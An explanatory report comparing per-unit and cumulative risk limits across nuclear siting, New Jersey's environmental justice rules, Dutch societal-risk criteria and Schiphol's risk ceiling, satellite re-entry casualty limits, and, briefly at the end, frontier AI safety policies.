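A dose-based siting test makes sense for one small reactor, since a small core cannot contaminate as large an area as a big one. But the test does not count other reactors nearby. If 50 microreactors surrounded a city and each kept its dose low enough, all of them would pass, although the city would have about 50 times the chance of an evacuation that it had with one.

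### New Jersey's cumulative impacts law

A 2020 New Jersey law makes the burden a community already bears part of the decision on a new permit. The state's Department of Environmental Protection adopted the detailed rules in 2023. The law mostly covers everyday pollution, but regulators face the same question as at Canvey of how to treat one more source when the existing ones belong to other people.

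*New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules* (Antzoulis, 2026) describes how the state's environmental justice law works. The law covers eight kinds of facility, including major sources of air pollution, landfills and scrap metal yards, when they are in an "overburdened community". The definition of that term depends on who lives in a place and, oddly, not on how polluted it is. A census block group qualifies if at least 35% of households have low incomes, at least 40% of residents are members of a minority or of a state-recognised tribe, or at least 40% of households have limited English.

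Next, the applicant writes an impact statement and holds a public hearing. The department then counts how many of 26 "stressors", or sources of environmental and health harm, are worse than in a comparison area. If a new facility would "cause or contribute to" a cumulative burden higher than other communities bear, the department must refuse the permit unless the facility serves a compelling public interest. Jobs and tax revenue do not count as such an interest. According to Mondaq's *New Jersey Appellate Division Affirms NJDEP Environmental Justice Rules*, the facility has to meet an essential environmental, health or safety need of the community itself, with no reasonable alternative.

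The rules are much more lenient for existing plants. When one applies to expand or to renew a major air permit, the department can impose conditions but cannot refuse the application.

Suppose 20 plants in a district each emit 5 tonnes of soot a year, and a new one would emit 1 tonne. The new plant would add only 1% to the total, but the department would probably have to refuse it while the other 20 kept operating. Powers and Sieber raised this objection to a site-wide limit for reactors. It is weaker here because the state can tighten conditions on old plants when their permits come up for renewal, but the new plant is still restricted because of pollution from others.

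The law also does not cap statewide pollution. Its test compares one community with others, so a company that the department refuses can build the same plant in a less burdened place. This is a sensible way to share harm more fairly, but total emissions could stay the same or rise.

In New Jersey, the state calculates the total. The department publishes its data on all 26 stressors in an online map, so a scrap yard does not have to carry out a study of its neighbours like HSE's at Canvey, which cost £400,000. No company is responsible for the total, and each has to account for it only when it needs a permit.

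#### The court challenge

A scrap industry association and a labour group representing the engineers' union and employers sued to overturn the rules. A state appeals court unanimously upheld them on 5 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Environmental Justice Rules Survive Industry Challenge* (2026). In July the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to review four parts of the rules.

The first question is whether the rules can apply to a plant in an empty industrial block next to an overburdened community. The challengers note that the law refers to facilities in such communities, and argue that a block without residents cannot be one. The department is clearly right about the risk, since smoke crosses the boundary, but it is less clear whether the legislature gave it the power to apply the rules there.

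The court will also consider which plants count as new. The department treats a plant as new if it was operating without a required approval when the rules took effect, even if it had been there for decades. A scrap yard with a gap in its paperwork could therefore lose its permit rather than keep it with conditions. The third dispute concerns the requirement that major air sources use the most effective pollution control technology available, regardless of cost, if they expand or seek the public interest exception.

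Finally, the challengers argue that the map is in effect a binding rule that the department should have opened to public comment. The appeals court disagreed because applicants could collect the data themselves. Since 31 March 2026, however, the department has required new applications to use the map's updated data. This question matters for any such scheme because whoever chooses the data largely decides which communities are already at their limit. The rules remain in force while the appeal continues.

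## The Netherlands: a national limit divided among sites and a ceiling for Schiphol airport

HSE added up the risks from all the plants at Canvey Island, but it had no rule for how much of a total each plant could use. Dutch engineers proposed such a rule in the 1990s. It divides a national limit on deaths equally among all sites, so each site's share shrinks as the number of sites grows. The Dutch government has also set a legal ceiling on the combined crash risk of all flights at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport.

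### Curves of frequency against number of deaths

Engineers often describe a site's societal risk with a frequency–number curve, or FN curve. For each number of deaths n, the curve gives the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people. Suppose a chemical plant has two possible accidents, a fire that kills 3 people once in 10,000 years and a toxic cloud that kills 50 once in a million years. Accidents that kill at least 3 people then happen 101 times per million years. For any n from 4 to 50, accidents that kill at least n people happen once per million years.

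A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph, and a site passes if its curve stays below the limit for every n. The Dutch limit for one industrial site, called the guide value, is

highest permitted frequency per year = 0.001 ÷ n²

This permits an accident with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more deaths at most once in 10 million years. The fire in the example is within the limit for 3 deaths, which is 111 accidents per million years. The toxic cloud exceeds the limit for 50 deaths, which is 0.4 accidents per million years, even though the fire kills six times as many people on average.

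Because n, the number of deaths, is squared, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times as rare. HSE's Canvey benchmark required it to be only ten times as rare, which gives a death in a large accident the same weight as a death in a small one.

Officials have used the guide value since the late 1980s. According to TU Delft, a local authority may approve a site above the line, but it must justify accepting the risk of any site, even one below the line. Sites must also keep the individual risk at new homes and schools below 1 in a million a year. Vrijling (2014) adds in *Multi layer safety* that these rules cover only deaths and neglect economic damage.

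The guide value is a per-unit target, so the national total can still grow with the number of sites.

### From a national limit to a share for each site

The Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, known as TAW, proposed judging societal risk for the whole country first. Houben, Vrijling and van Hengel (1995), in *A framework for risk evaluation*, set out the approach, on the grounds that many acceptable local decisions can add up to a national risk that society rejects. For each activity, such as running chemical plants, the rule is

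mean + k × standard deviation < β × 100

where the mean is the expected number of deaths per year in the whole country, and the standard deviation measures how much the yearly number varies. The factor k expresses how much society dislikes large disasters, and TAW proposed a value of 3. The factor β is larger for activities whose risks people accept more readily.

The standard deviation makes the rule stricter for rare disasters. An accident that kills one person with a 1 in 100 chance per year causes 0.01 deaths a year on average, and so does an accident that kills 100 with a 1 in 10,000 chance. But the standard deviation is 0.1 for the small accident and 1 for the large one, so with k = 3 the small accident counts as 0.31 towards the limit and the large one as 3.01.

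To get a limit for each site, suppose there are N_A independent sites, and each has a chance p per year of an accident that kills N people. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the deaths at one site is about p × N² when p is small. Variances of independent sites add up, so for the whole country

mean = N_A × p × N

standard deviation = N × √(N_A × p)

If accidents are rare, the standard deviation is much larger than the mean, so the mean can be ignored. The national rule becomes

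k × N × √(N_A × p) < β × 100

and solving for p gives

p < C ÷ N², where C = (β × 100 ÷ (k × √N_A))²

This has the same form as the guide value. TU Delft credits the formula for C to a 1998 paper by Vrijling and colleagues, and notes that it gives the guide value when β is 0.03, k is 3 and there are 1,000 sites. The calculation is (3 ÷ (3 × √1,000))² = 0.001. The table keeps β and k fixed and varies the number of sites.

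| Sites | C | Limit for a 100-death accident at one site | The same accident anywhere in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.002 | Once in 5 million years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Once in 10 million years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | Once in 20 million years | Once in 10,000 years |
| 4,000 | 0.00025 | Once in 40 million years | Once in 10,000 years |

Doubling the number of sites halves each site's share, so the national risk stays the same.

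Ignoring the mean makes little difference for large accidents. If each of 1,000 sites could have an accident that kills ten people, with a probability at the site's limit, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 1. The total, which is the mean plus three standard deviations, is then 3.1 against a limit of 3. For accidents that kill one person, the total is 4.

The assumption that each site has accidents of only one size matters more. If a site's curve follows the guide value from 1 death to 1,000, its variance is about 13 times that of a site whose curve reaches the guide value at a single point. A thousand sites that follow the guide value over this range would each comply with it, but together they would exceed the national limit about fourfold.

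### Choosing β

TAW took its values of β from accident statistics, on the theory that people's behaviour shows which risks they accept. It set β at 1 for a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, about the risk young men face in traffic.

| Activity | Yearly risk of death | β |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Riding a motorcycle | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Driving a car | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
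| Living in an area that can flood | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Living near a factory or a liquefied gas filling station | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |

Climbers choose their risk and enjoy the benefit, whereas a factory's neighbours usually do neither.

The table gives a β of 0.01 for factories, but the formula matches the guide value only with a β of 0.03. Because C depends on the square of β, using 0.01 would make the limit nine times stricter. The guide value is also older than the formula, so the match shows only that some plausible assumptions lead to the number officials were already using, which is weak evidence that 0.001 is the right number.

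Accident statistics are also a doubtful guide to what society accepts. With a β of 1, the national rule allows fewer than 100 deaths a year from driving, but traffic kills about 650 people a year in the Netherlands. The statistics cannot show whether society tolerates far more deaths than the rule assumes, or finds the present number unacceptable but has failed to reduce it.

Engineers proposed these values, but Vrijling considers the acceptable level of risk a political decision that should be made democratically, with calculations as advice. A lower β also means that companies spend more on safety or towns give up more building land. *Three Conceptions of Quantified Societal Risk* (Stallen, Geerts and Vrijling, 1996) describes models of societal risk as ways to structure how these and other costs of decisions fall on different people.

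### Objections to the formula

#### Sites that fail together

The formula assumes that sites are independent, which is a poor assumption for floods because one event can flood several dike rings, as Jonkman and colleagues found. With about 100 rings and a β of 0.1, C is 0.11, so a ring where a flood would kill 100 people may flood at most once in 90,000 years. If every storm that floods one ring floods ten, each disaster kills ten times as many people and happens a tenth as often as the separate floods would. The national variance is then ten times as high, so each ring may flood at most once in 900,000 years. If all 100 rings always flooded together, each would need a limit 100 times stricter than the formula gives.

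A simple correction is to divide C by the number of sites that typically fail together. The correction is small for chemical plants scattered across the country but larger for a cluster like Canvey, where a fire at one plant could spread to others.

#### Counting and splitting sites

The formula allows a company more total risk if it registers one site as several. Suppose a plant has ten tanks, each able to cause an accident that kills ten people. If the plant is one site, the tanks together may have such an accident once in 100,000 years. If the company registers each tank as a separate site, each may have one that often, and the neighbours' permitted risk is ten times as high. EUROCONTROL worried that air traffic control providers would split up their systems for the same reason.

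Officials can prevent this by treating all the tanks that threaten the same neighbours as one site, whoever owns them. Physical separation is harder to judge. Suppose a company replaces one plant that could kill 100 people with ten plants in different places that could each kill ten. The limit would allow the old plant an average of one such accident every 10 million years, but it would allow the ten new plants together one every 10,000 years. The worst accident would kill fewer people, but the expected number of deaths would be 100 times as high.

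The formula reduces each site's share as sites are added, but an increase from 1,000 to 1,009 sites cuts each share by less than 1%, so the company that split its plant gains far more than it loses. The guide value stays at 0.001 whatever the number of sites. A government could avoid the problem by giving each company a fixed part of the national limit, which the company would have to divide among any new sites.

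Equal shares also do not reflect what each site needs. A warehouse that uses a hundredth of its share cannot transfer the rest to a refinery that would have to spend millions to meet the limit. TU Delft notes that the national limit could be divided differently among dike rings of different sizes.

#### Limit lines as a test of safety

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. A site fails if its curve crosses the line anywhere, so the result depends on its worst point rather than its total harm. The table compares two imaginary plants.

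| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that kill 10 people, per million years | 11 | 9 |
| Accidents that kill 3 people, per million years | None | 100 |
| Expected deaths per million years | 110 | 390 |
| Result under the guide value | Fails | Passes |

Plant B kills more than three times as many people on average, but it passes because its curve stays just below the line at both points. Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. An analyst would score the harm of each possible accident, multiply each score by the accident's frequency and add up the results. The score can rise faster than the number of deaths if society especially wants to avoid disasters. If the score is the square of the number of deaths, Plant A's total is 0.0011 a year and Plant B's is 0.0018, so B is worse by this measure too.

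The objection is convincing for the limit at each site but much less so for the national rule. For rare, independent accidents, the national variance is almost exactly the sum of frequency × deaths² over every possible accident in the country. A government could therefore divide that sum directly among sites. With β = 0.03 and k = 3, the national total would be about 1, and each of 1,000 sites would get 0.001. Plant A would narrowly fail and Plant B would fail by a wide margin. This method would also deal with sites whose curves follow the guide value over a wide range, because the sum includes accidents of every size.

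Any single formula is also open to the criticism that risk problems differ in nature. In *Risk is more than just a number* (1996), a committee of the Health Council of the Netherlands wanted the government to fit its approach to each problem. TAW's β makes some allowance for different activities, but it reduces voluntariness and benefit to one number. Flood policy instead combined several criteria. In TU Delft's example, engineers calculate the flood probability permitted by individual risk, by societal risk and by a comparison of costs and benefits, and choose the lowest. The government used this approach in developing the flood standards it introduced in 2017.

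### Schiphol and the risk of 1990

The TAW formula divides a national limit among many sites. At Schiphol, the government wanted to keep a single site's total risk constant while its traffic grew quickly.

According to *Ontwikkeling van het groepsrisico rond Schiphol, 1990-2010* (Post, Kooi and Weijts, 2005), a study for the Dutch environment ministry, the government adopted a "stand-still" principle in a 1995 planning decision, under which the risk to people around the airport was not to exceed its 1990 level. Officials measured this risk by adding up the individual risk at every home within the zone where that risk exceeded 1 in a million a year. The total therefore rose if flights became more frequent or if builders added homes in the zone. The government set no limit on societal risk.

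#### The ceiling on total risk weight

The airport's first traffic decree, which took effect in 2003, replaced this total with a different measure. Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Luchthavenverkeerbesluit Schiphol*, the transport ministry's draft of the decree, defines it as

total risk weight = average accident probability per flight × total maximum take-off weight of all flights

where a flight is one take-off or landing, and the total covers a year that starts on 1 November. The ceiling is 9.724 tonnes. Post and colleagues describe the total risk weight as the weight of aircraft expected to crash each year. If 500,000 flights a year have an average weight of 100 tonnes, the ceiling permits one crash per 5.1 million flights, or about one every ten years.

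The measure uses weight as a proxy for the damage a crash would do, which makes it easy to calculate. But multiplying average weight by average crash rate ignores any link between the two. Suppose 90% of flights weigh 60 tonnes and crash once in 10 million flights, while 10% weigh 300 tonnes and crash once in a million. The formula then gives less than half the true expected weight of crashed aircraft. This appears to matter at Schiphol, where, according to Post and colleagues' figures, the few older aircraft still flying in 2005 were much heavier on average than the newer ones.

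The decree does not divide the ceiling among airlines, so nobody has to choose each airline's share. The airport, air traffic control and the airlines may organise their operations as they like within the limits, but the law requires them to cooperate. If the total exceeds the ceiling, an inspector must impose measures to prevent another breach. A shared ceiling works here because one airport handles all the traffic and a single authority can check the total every year.

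#### How the growth fitted in

The number of flights at Schiphol doubled between 1990 and 2002. For 2005, Post and colleagues assumed that the airport would handle all the traffic its noise limits allowed. The last column divides the total risk weight by the number of flights.

| Year | Flights | Total risk weight | Risk weight per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 207,000 | About 5 tonnes | 24 grams |
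| 2002 | 410,000 | About 6 tonnes | 15 grams |
| 2005 (forecast) | 537,000 | About 8 tonnes | 15 grams |

Airlines replaced older aircraft with safer ones, so the risk weight per flight fell by almost 40% by 2002. But by 2005 the newest generation of aircraft made up 97% of the fleet, and Post and colleagues expected little further improvement from replacing the rest. Keeping the total at 5 tonnes with 537,000 flights would have required a risk weight of about 9 grams per flight, 60% below the 1990 level.

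The ceiling of 9.724 tonnes was almost twice the 1990 total, which allowed for this growth. When the government replaced the old rules, the law required the new ones to protect people equally well overall. It also requires every later decree to protect them at least as well as the first one did, so the 2003 decree replaced the 1990 level as the legal reference point. In November 2003 the deputy environment minister told parliament that the stand-still policy had never been realistic given the growth in air traffic.

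#### People under the flight paths

The total risk weight does not depend on how many people live or work near the runways. Post and colleagues therefore calculated societal risk separately, by combining crash probabilities and flight paths with the number of people in each building. They left out people on board and the roughly 55,000 people who worked at the airport. The table gives the yearly chance of a crash that kills more than a given number of people on the ground.

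| Deaths on the ground | 1990 | 2005 | Guide value for one industrial site |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 40 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| More than 100 | 1 in 135,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The chance of a disaster with more than 40 deaths doubled, although the total risk weight rose by only 60%. Offices and other businesses near the airport accounted for most of the difference, and their contribution to this risk more than quadrupled. For accidents that kill more than 40 people, Schiphol had about 120 times the risk that the guide value permitted at a single industrial site, although the guide value did not apply to the airport.

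These are calculated chances, and there is reason to suspect they were too low. In October 1992 a cargo aircraft that had just taken off from Schiphol crashed into blocks of flats in Amsterdam, killing 39 people on the ground. By these calculations, the chance of a crash that killed more than ten people on the ground between 1990 and 2005 was less than 1%. One crash cannot establish the true rate, but the ceiling depends on similar estimates of crash probability, so the real risk could be well above the calculated total.

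About 90% of the risk came from 12 square kilometres, 3% of the region's built-up land. Moving a flight path away from an office park could therefore reduce societal risk a lot without changing the total risk weight. New flight paths also moved risk from one place to another. Between 1990 and 2005, the chance of a disaster with more than 40 deaths rose in 87% of the map squares where it changed and fell in the rest. Even if the total had stayed at its 1990 level, some neighbourhoods would have become more dangerous.

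The government limits the number of people at risk through a separate land-use decree that restricts building near the runways. Post and colleagues found that restricting new development in the zones under existing policy would largely control the growth in societal risk, but that dense business parks could still create new high-risk places outside those zones.

### The rules at Schiphol now

The ceiling is still 9.724 tonnes. *Handhavingsrapportage Schiphol* (2026), the yearly report on the airport by the Dutch transport inspectorate (Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport), puts the total risk weight at 7.674 tonnes for the year to October 2025. That is 2% more than a year earlier, 21% below the ceiling and about 50% above the 1990 total. If the average accident probability stayed the same, the total weight of aircraft using the airport could grow by 27% before the total risk weight reached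 the ceiling.

The government's limit on flights, adopted because of noise, is likely to restrict the risk before the ceiling does. According to the infrastructure minister's letter to parliament, *Beantwoording schriftelijk overleg inzake de brief over de voorhang van het ontwerpbesluit* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026), the government capped traffic at 478,000 flights a year from November 2025. In March 2026, the country's highest administrative court annulled the decree containing this cap. The minister planned to include the cap in a complete revision of the airport's traffic rules and aimed for it to take effect on 1 November 2026. With 478,000 flights a year, the airport would reach the risk ceiling only if the risk weight averaged 20 grams per flight, a third more than in 2005.

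The draft revision, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Besluit tot wijziging van het Luchthavenverkeerbesluit Schiphol*, would later let the cap rise in three steps to 500,000 flights. It leaves the ceiling of 9.724 tonnes alone but removes the formula for total risk weight from the decree, letting the minister set the calculation method in a separate regulation. The method would be easier to update, but the calculated total could also change without any change in traffic. If new accident statistics led the minister to lower the assumed crash probability by 20%, the 2025 total would fall to 6.1 tonnes, and the total weight of aircraft could grow by 58% instead of 27% before reaching the ceiling.

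## Satellites: a casualty limit per re-entry and very large constellations

Schiphol's ceiling covers all of a year's flights together, but American rules for objects falling from space limit the risk from each launch and each re-entry, the return of an object from orbit through the atmosphere. The limit is 0.0001 expected casualties, where a casualty is a death or a serious injury. Regulators adopted it when few objects came down each year. Companies now plan constellations, fleets that work together, of tens of thousands of satellites and in one case a million.

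### How the limit works

Engineers calculate the expected casualties from a launch or re-entry as

expected casualties = P × A × D

where P is the chance that debris falls, A is its casualty area, and D is the number of people per unit of area where it may land. The casualty area is the area in which a fragment would hit a person standing there. A person takes up about 0.36 square metres seen from above, so even a tiny fragment has a casualty area of at least that much. Analysts ignore fragments that land with less than 15 joules of energy, about as much as a 1.5 kg weight dropped from one metre.

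Suppose a rocket fails in one launch out of 50, and each failure drops debris with a casualty area of 1,000 square metres over land with five people per square kilometre. Each launch causes 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.000005 = 0.0001 expected casualties, which is the limit.

For a satellite that falls at random, P is 1. If its orbit is tilted 53 degrees to the equator, it can land anywhere between 53 degrees north and 53 degrees south. In 2035 that band will have an average of about 19 people per square kilometre, including the oceans and weighted by the time the satellite spends over each latitude. A satellite whose debris has a casualty area of 3 square metres would cause about 0.6 casualties per 10,000 re-entries, which is within the limit.

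LegalFix's *Acceptable reusable launch vehicle risk* reproduces the rule as it stood for re-entering vehicles. That rule also limited the risk to any one person to 1 in a million per mission. The US government had in 2001 set a casualty risk of 1 in 10,000 as a guideline for large falling objects. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites because they transmit radio signals, applies the same figure to each satellite.

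The rationale for the limit did include an estimate of total risk. Wilde (2014), in *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry*, compared launches with airliners, which caused about one casualty on the ground per million flights between 1984 and 2003. A launch at the limit is as dangerous to people below as 100 airliner flights. Wilde calculated that the limit would mean about one casualty in 50 years from all the world's space operations, and wanted criteria under which nobody should expect a casualty for many years. One casualty in 50 years corresponds to 200 launches and re-entries a year at the limit.

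The US Air Force waived the limit for 37 of its 66 launches between 2011 and 2018, because replacing the rockets that exceeded it would have cost too much.

### The FAA's estimate for 2035

Congress asked the FAA in 2020 to examine the risk from falling satellites. The agency hired the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, and published its calculations in *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023). The analysts assumed that 12 constellations proposed to the FCC by March 2021 would be complete by 2035. They also assumed that each company would replace its satellites at the end of their design life and let the old ones fall at random.

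That gave 54,902 satellites in orbit, with about 9,800 re-entering each year. To estimate how much would survive, the analysts used a NASA prediction that a 560 kg satellite from Iridium, an older communications network, would leave debris with a casualty area of about 6 square metres, or 1.07 square metres per 100 kg. From this they estimated that 28,000 dangerous fragments would reach the ground each year.

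| Source of debris | Expected casualties per year |
|---|---|
| All re-entries in 2021 | 0.07 |
| Constellation satellites in 2035 | 0.61 |
| The same, without SpaceX's satellites | 0.08 |
| Upper stages of the rockets that launch them, if all fall at random | 0.17 |
| The same upper stages, if one in ten falls at random | 0.017 |

The estimate for satellites is six times that of Ailor (2020), who put the risk from large constellations at up to one casualty every ten years. The FAA describes an average of 0.61 casualties a year as a 61% yearly chance that debris kills someone on the ground. That overstates the risk, because the average implies a 46% chance of at least one casualty, and casualties include people who survive their injuries. The analysts also assumed that everyone is outdoors.

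The average satellite in the study causes 0.62 casualties per 10,000 re-entries, which is within the limit. The upper stages, the last parts of the rockets, cause 0.17 casualties a year over 119 launches, which works out to 14 times the limit for each stage.

The FAA proposed in 2023 to require companies to remove upper stages from orbit, but withdrew the rule in January 2026. ProPublica quotes research by Ewan Wright and colleagues that puts the chance of a death from rocket debris in the next decade at 20% to 29%. That averages one death every 29 to 45 years from rockets alone, which is worse than Wilde's one casualty every 50 years. Some companies are leaving fewer stages in orbit without a rule. SpaceX, which launches most of the world's satellites, says it left 13 upper stages in orbit from 134 launches in 2024 and three from 165 in 2025.

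### SpaceX's objections

SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites account for over 85% of the projected risk. The company says they burn up completely. SpaceNews' *SpaceX slams FAA report on falling space debris danger* (2023) describes a letter in which SpaceX engineer David Goldstein called the FAA's analysis "deeply flawed".

Goldstein's best point is that SpaceX tried to make its satellites burn up, while Iridium's designers did not. The ratio of debris to mass for one design is therefore weak evidence about the other. The FAA conceded that if SpaceX is right, the increase over today's risk is minimal.

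His other objections matter less. He noted that companies had since dropped 7,518 satellites from their plans, which would reduce the total from 0.61 to about 0.52. He said that SpaceX disposes of more than 99% of its satellites successfully, while the FAA doubted that the industry reaches 90%. The casualty estimate does not depend on the disposal rate, because it assumes that every satellite comes down on schedule. The study also includes 3,236 of Amazon's satellites, although he complained that it ignored Amazon's constellation.

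By October 2023, 358 Starlink satellites had re-entered and nobody had reported any debris from them. This is weak evidence that none reached the ground, since most debris falls in the sea or where nobody looks. People have recovered debris from fewer than 90 re-entries since 1960. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported in October 2023 that the Aerospace Corporation was in contact with SpaceX "to review and update the data".

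In August 2024 a 2.5 kg piece of aluminium was found on a farm in Saskatchewan. SpaceX's engineers traced it to the lid of a modem on a Starlink satellite that had come down after a failed launch. Both NASA's software and the European Space Agency's had predicted that the lid would burn up. SpaceX says it is the only Starlink fragment known to have survived. One fragment is not enough to confirm the FAA's figure of three per satellite, but operators use the same kind of software to show that they meet the limit, so their predictions of zero debris may also be wrong.

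SpaceX still reports "no calculable risk to life on the ground", and its July status report (SpaceX, 2026) adds that it steers satellites to come down over unpopulated regions. *SpaceX vaporizes 260 Starlink satellites in six months using Earth's atmosphere* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) covers re-entries between December 2025 and May 2026, a rate of about 520 a year. Even at the FAA study's estimate, that rate would injure or kill someone only once in about 30 years, so the casualty record cannot test SpaceX's claim soon.

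### A constellation replaced every five years

If a company replaces its satellites every five years, a fifth of them re-enter each year. The table gives the expected casualties per year for three sizes of constellation. The first is about the size of Starlink in 2026, the second is SpaceX's total in the FAA study, and the third is the size of the newest application. In the third row, a fragment has a casualty area of 1 square metre.

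| Risk per satellite | 10,000 satellites | 42,000 satellites | 1 million satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 0.2 | 0.84 | 20 |
| 6 in 100,000 (the FAA study's estimate for Starlink) | 0.12 | 0.5 | 12 |
| One satellite in 100 drops one fragment | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Nothing survives (SpaceX's claim) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

SpaceX has asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites as an orbital data centre for AI. According to Scientific American, about 14,000 active satellites orbit the Earth, and companies and governments have proposed some 1.7 million. *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste* estimates that about 200,000 of the million would retire each year, and notes that SpaceX would push at least some of them away from Earth instead of letting them fall. Any satellites disposed of this way would lower the figures in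 the last column.

Tom's Hardware reports that each new satellite weighs 2,700 pounds, about 1,200 kg. If they left as much debris per kilogram as Iridium's, the risk from each would be about 2.5 times the limit. SpaceX would have to make them burn up more thoroughly or steer them into empty ocean. If it successfully steered 99% of 200,000 satellites a year and the rest fell at random, each with a risk at the limit, the expected total would be 0.2 casualties a year.

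To keep to Wilde's one casualty in 50 years, 200,000 random re-entries a year would each need a casualty risk of 1 in 10 million, a thousandth of the limit. This is easier to check than a reactor's accident rate because engineers can look for fragments instead of waiting for injuries. At that risk, about one satellite in 190 could drop a single fragment. If observers followed 570 re-entries closely enough to see any fragment and saw none, they would have 95% confidence that the design met this standard. Observing them would be difficult because satellites that fall at random come down all over the world.

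The FAA argues that individual risk is a better measure than the total, because casualties are so rare. In its projection for 2035, any one person's yearly risk is about 1 in 13 billion. Even 20 casualties a year would mean a risk of roughly 1 in 400 million per person, too small for anyone to notice. But by Wilde's comparison, 200,000 re-entries, each at the limit, would pose as much risk to people on the ground as 20 million airliner flights, half the number flown in 2024. Much of that risk would fall on people in China, India and Indonesia, who have no say in American licensing.

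### Sharing out a yearly limit

In 2019 the US government revised its standard practices to recommend that operators of 100 or more satellites limit their cumulative casualty risk, but it gave no number. The Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, recommends assessing the risk of a whole system each year. When the FCC asked for views on a cumulative limit, operators of large constellations mostly preferred the limit per satellite, while others preferred a limit on total risk.

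The FAA listed practical questions about a yearly risk budget. One was whether regulators would grant shares first come, first served, or split the budget equally among that year's applicants, who would then all have to apply by the start of the year. Another was whether a satellite would count in the year it launches or the year it re-enters, which is hard to forecast.

No simple rule for dividing a total risk budget among satellite operators works well. If the budget were one casualty in 50 years, nine operators with equal shares could each bring down only 22 satellites a year if every re-entry carried the maximum allowed risk, whether they owned 100 satellites or 30,000. First come, first served would let one large operator use nearly the whole budget. Shares in proportion to the number of satellites would be fairer to customers, but would reward companies for launching more.

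The FAA has no authority over satellites that foreign companies launch abroad, so if an operator launched half its constellation on foreign rockets, the agency could count only the other half. The 2023 study also left out a Chinese plan for 13,000 satellites.

### Collisions in orbit

The corresponding limit for collisions is a 1 in 1,000 chance per satellite. At that rate, 100 satellites would have 0.1 collisions on average over their lives. With 42,000 satellites the average is 42, and with a million it is 1,000, or 200 a year if each satellite lasts five years. Secure World Foundation, a research group on space policy, told the FCC that limits per satellite "compound quickly over tens of thousands of satellites", and that meeting them does not show that a constellation is safe.

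Working satellites stay well below the limit because they can move out of the way. Operators usually move a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000, but SpaceX does so at 3 in 10 million. Its satellites made about 207,000 such manoeuvres in six months. If each of those encounters had carried a risk just below the usual threshold and SpaceX had ignored them all, about 21 collisions would be expected. With a risk just below SpaceX's own threshold, the expected number would be 0.06. SpaceX has in effect tightened a per-unit target because its fleet is large, which is what Lundberg wanted aviation to do.

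Manoeuvres also increase with fleet size. At the present rate of about 42 per satellite a year, a million satellites would make about 115,000 a day. The rate per satellite would probably rise too, since satellites in crowded orbits pass close to each other more often.

Satellites that stop working cannot manoeuvre to avoid collisions. If 1% of each generation failed in orbit, a constellation of 42,000 satellites would leave 420 dead ones per generation, and a constellation of a million would leave 10,000. Starlink reported one failed satellite in orbit and expected to have none by the end of 2025, but SpaceX's July 2026 report lists at least three that had lost contact and not re-entered. One collision also makes others more likely. An American satellite and a dead Russian one collided in 2009 and produced more than 2,300 trackable pieces, each of which could hit something else.

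SpaceX retires satellites before they are likely to fail, which reduces the danger in orbit but increases the number of re-entries. As the National Academies put it, removing old objects transfers risk from space to the ground. A regulator that limited total risk in only one of these places could therefore increase it in the other.

### What the FCC has decided

In its 2020 debris rules, the FCC asked for comments on collision risk for systems of many satellites (Federal Register, 2020). The FCC had set no cumulative limit on casualties by the time the FAA published its report in 2023.

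On 22 July 2026 the FCC replaced its satellite rules with Part 100, which DLA Piper's *FCC overhauls space and satellite licensing process* (2026) describes as an overhaul of licensing for satellites and ground stations. Under the FCC's order *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), the agency presumes that an application is in the public interest if it complies with the rules, an approach the order calls "default to yes". Applicants certify that they comply instead of writing long explanations. The FCC may also grant a licence on condition that the company settles its debris plans later. In the same order it asked for comments on further changes to its debris rules.

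Presuming approval makes the wording of each rule more important. If a rule covers one satellite at a time, a company can certify that its design complies, and officials have less reason to multiply the risk per satellite by 200,000. Secure World Foundation supports faster licensing but wants the FCC to require SpaceX to analyse and disclose the cumulative collision risk of its data centre constellation.

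Earthjustice, an environmental law group, published a petition for a single environmental study of all the proposed data centre constellations, mainly because of their effects on the ozone layer and the night sky. SpaceX (2026) opposed environmental review by the FCC in March 2026, arguing that agencies such as the FAA, NASA and the Space Force already do this work. But the FAA had told Congress that its own review of satellites excludes anything the FCC regulates.

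## Frontier AI: what current rules and company policies limit

Satellite operators must meet a casualty limit for each re-entry, although nobody limits the total across re-entries. Developers of frontier AI have no numerical limit on risk. In voluntary safety policies, they list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promise stronger protections for a model that has one. The main policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Governments mostly require developers to publish such policies, report serious incidents or hire auditors. None of the three policies sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, for one model or for all models together, and neither does the EU's code of practice or California's law.

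| Rule or policy | Status in December 2026 | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | All the company's deployed models, in reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI's framework | Voluntary, under revision | One model |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Voluntary | One model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | One model |
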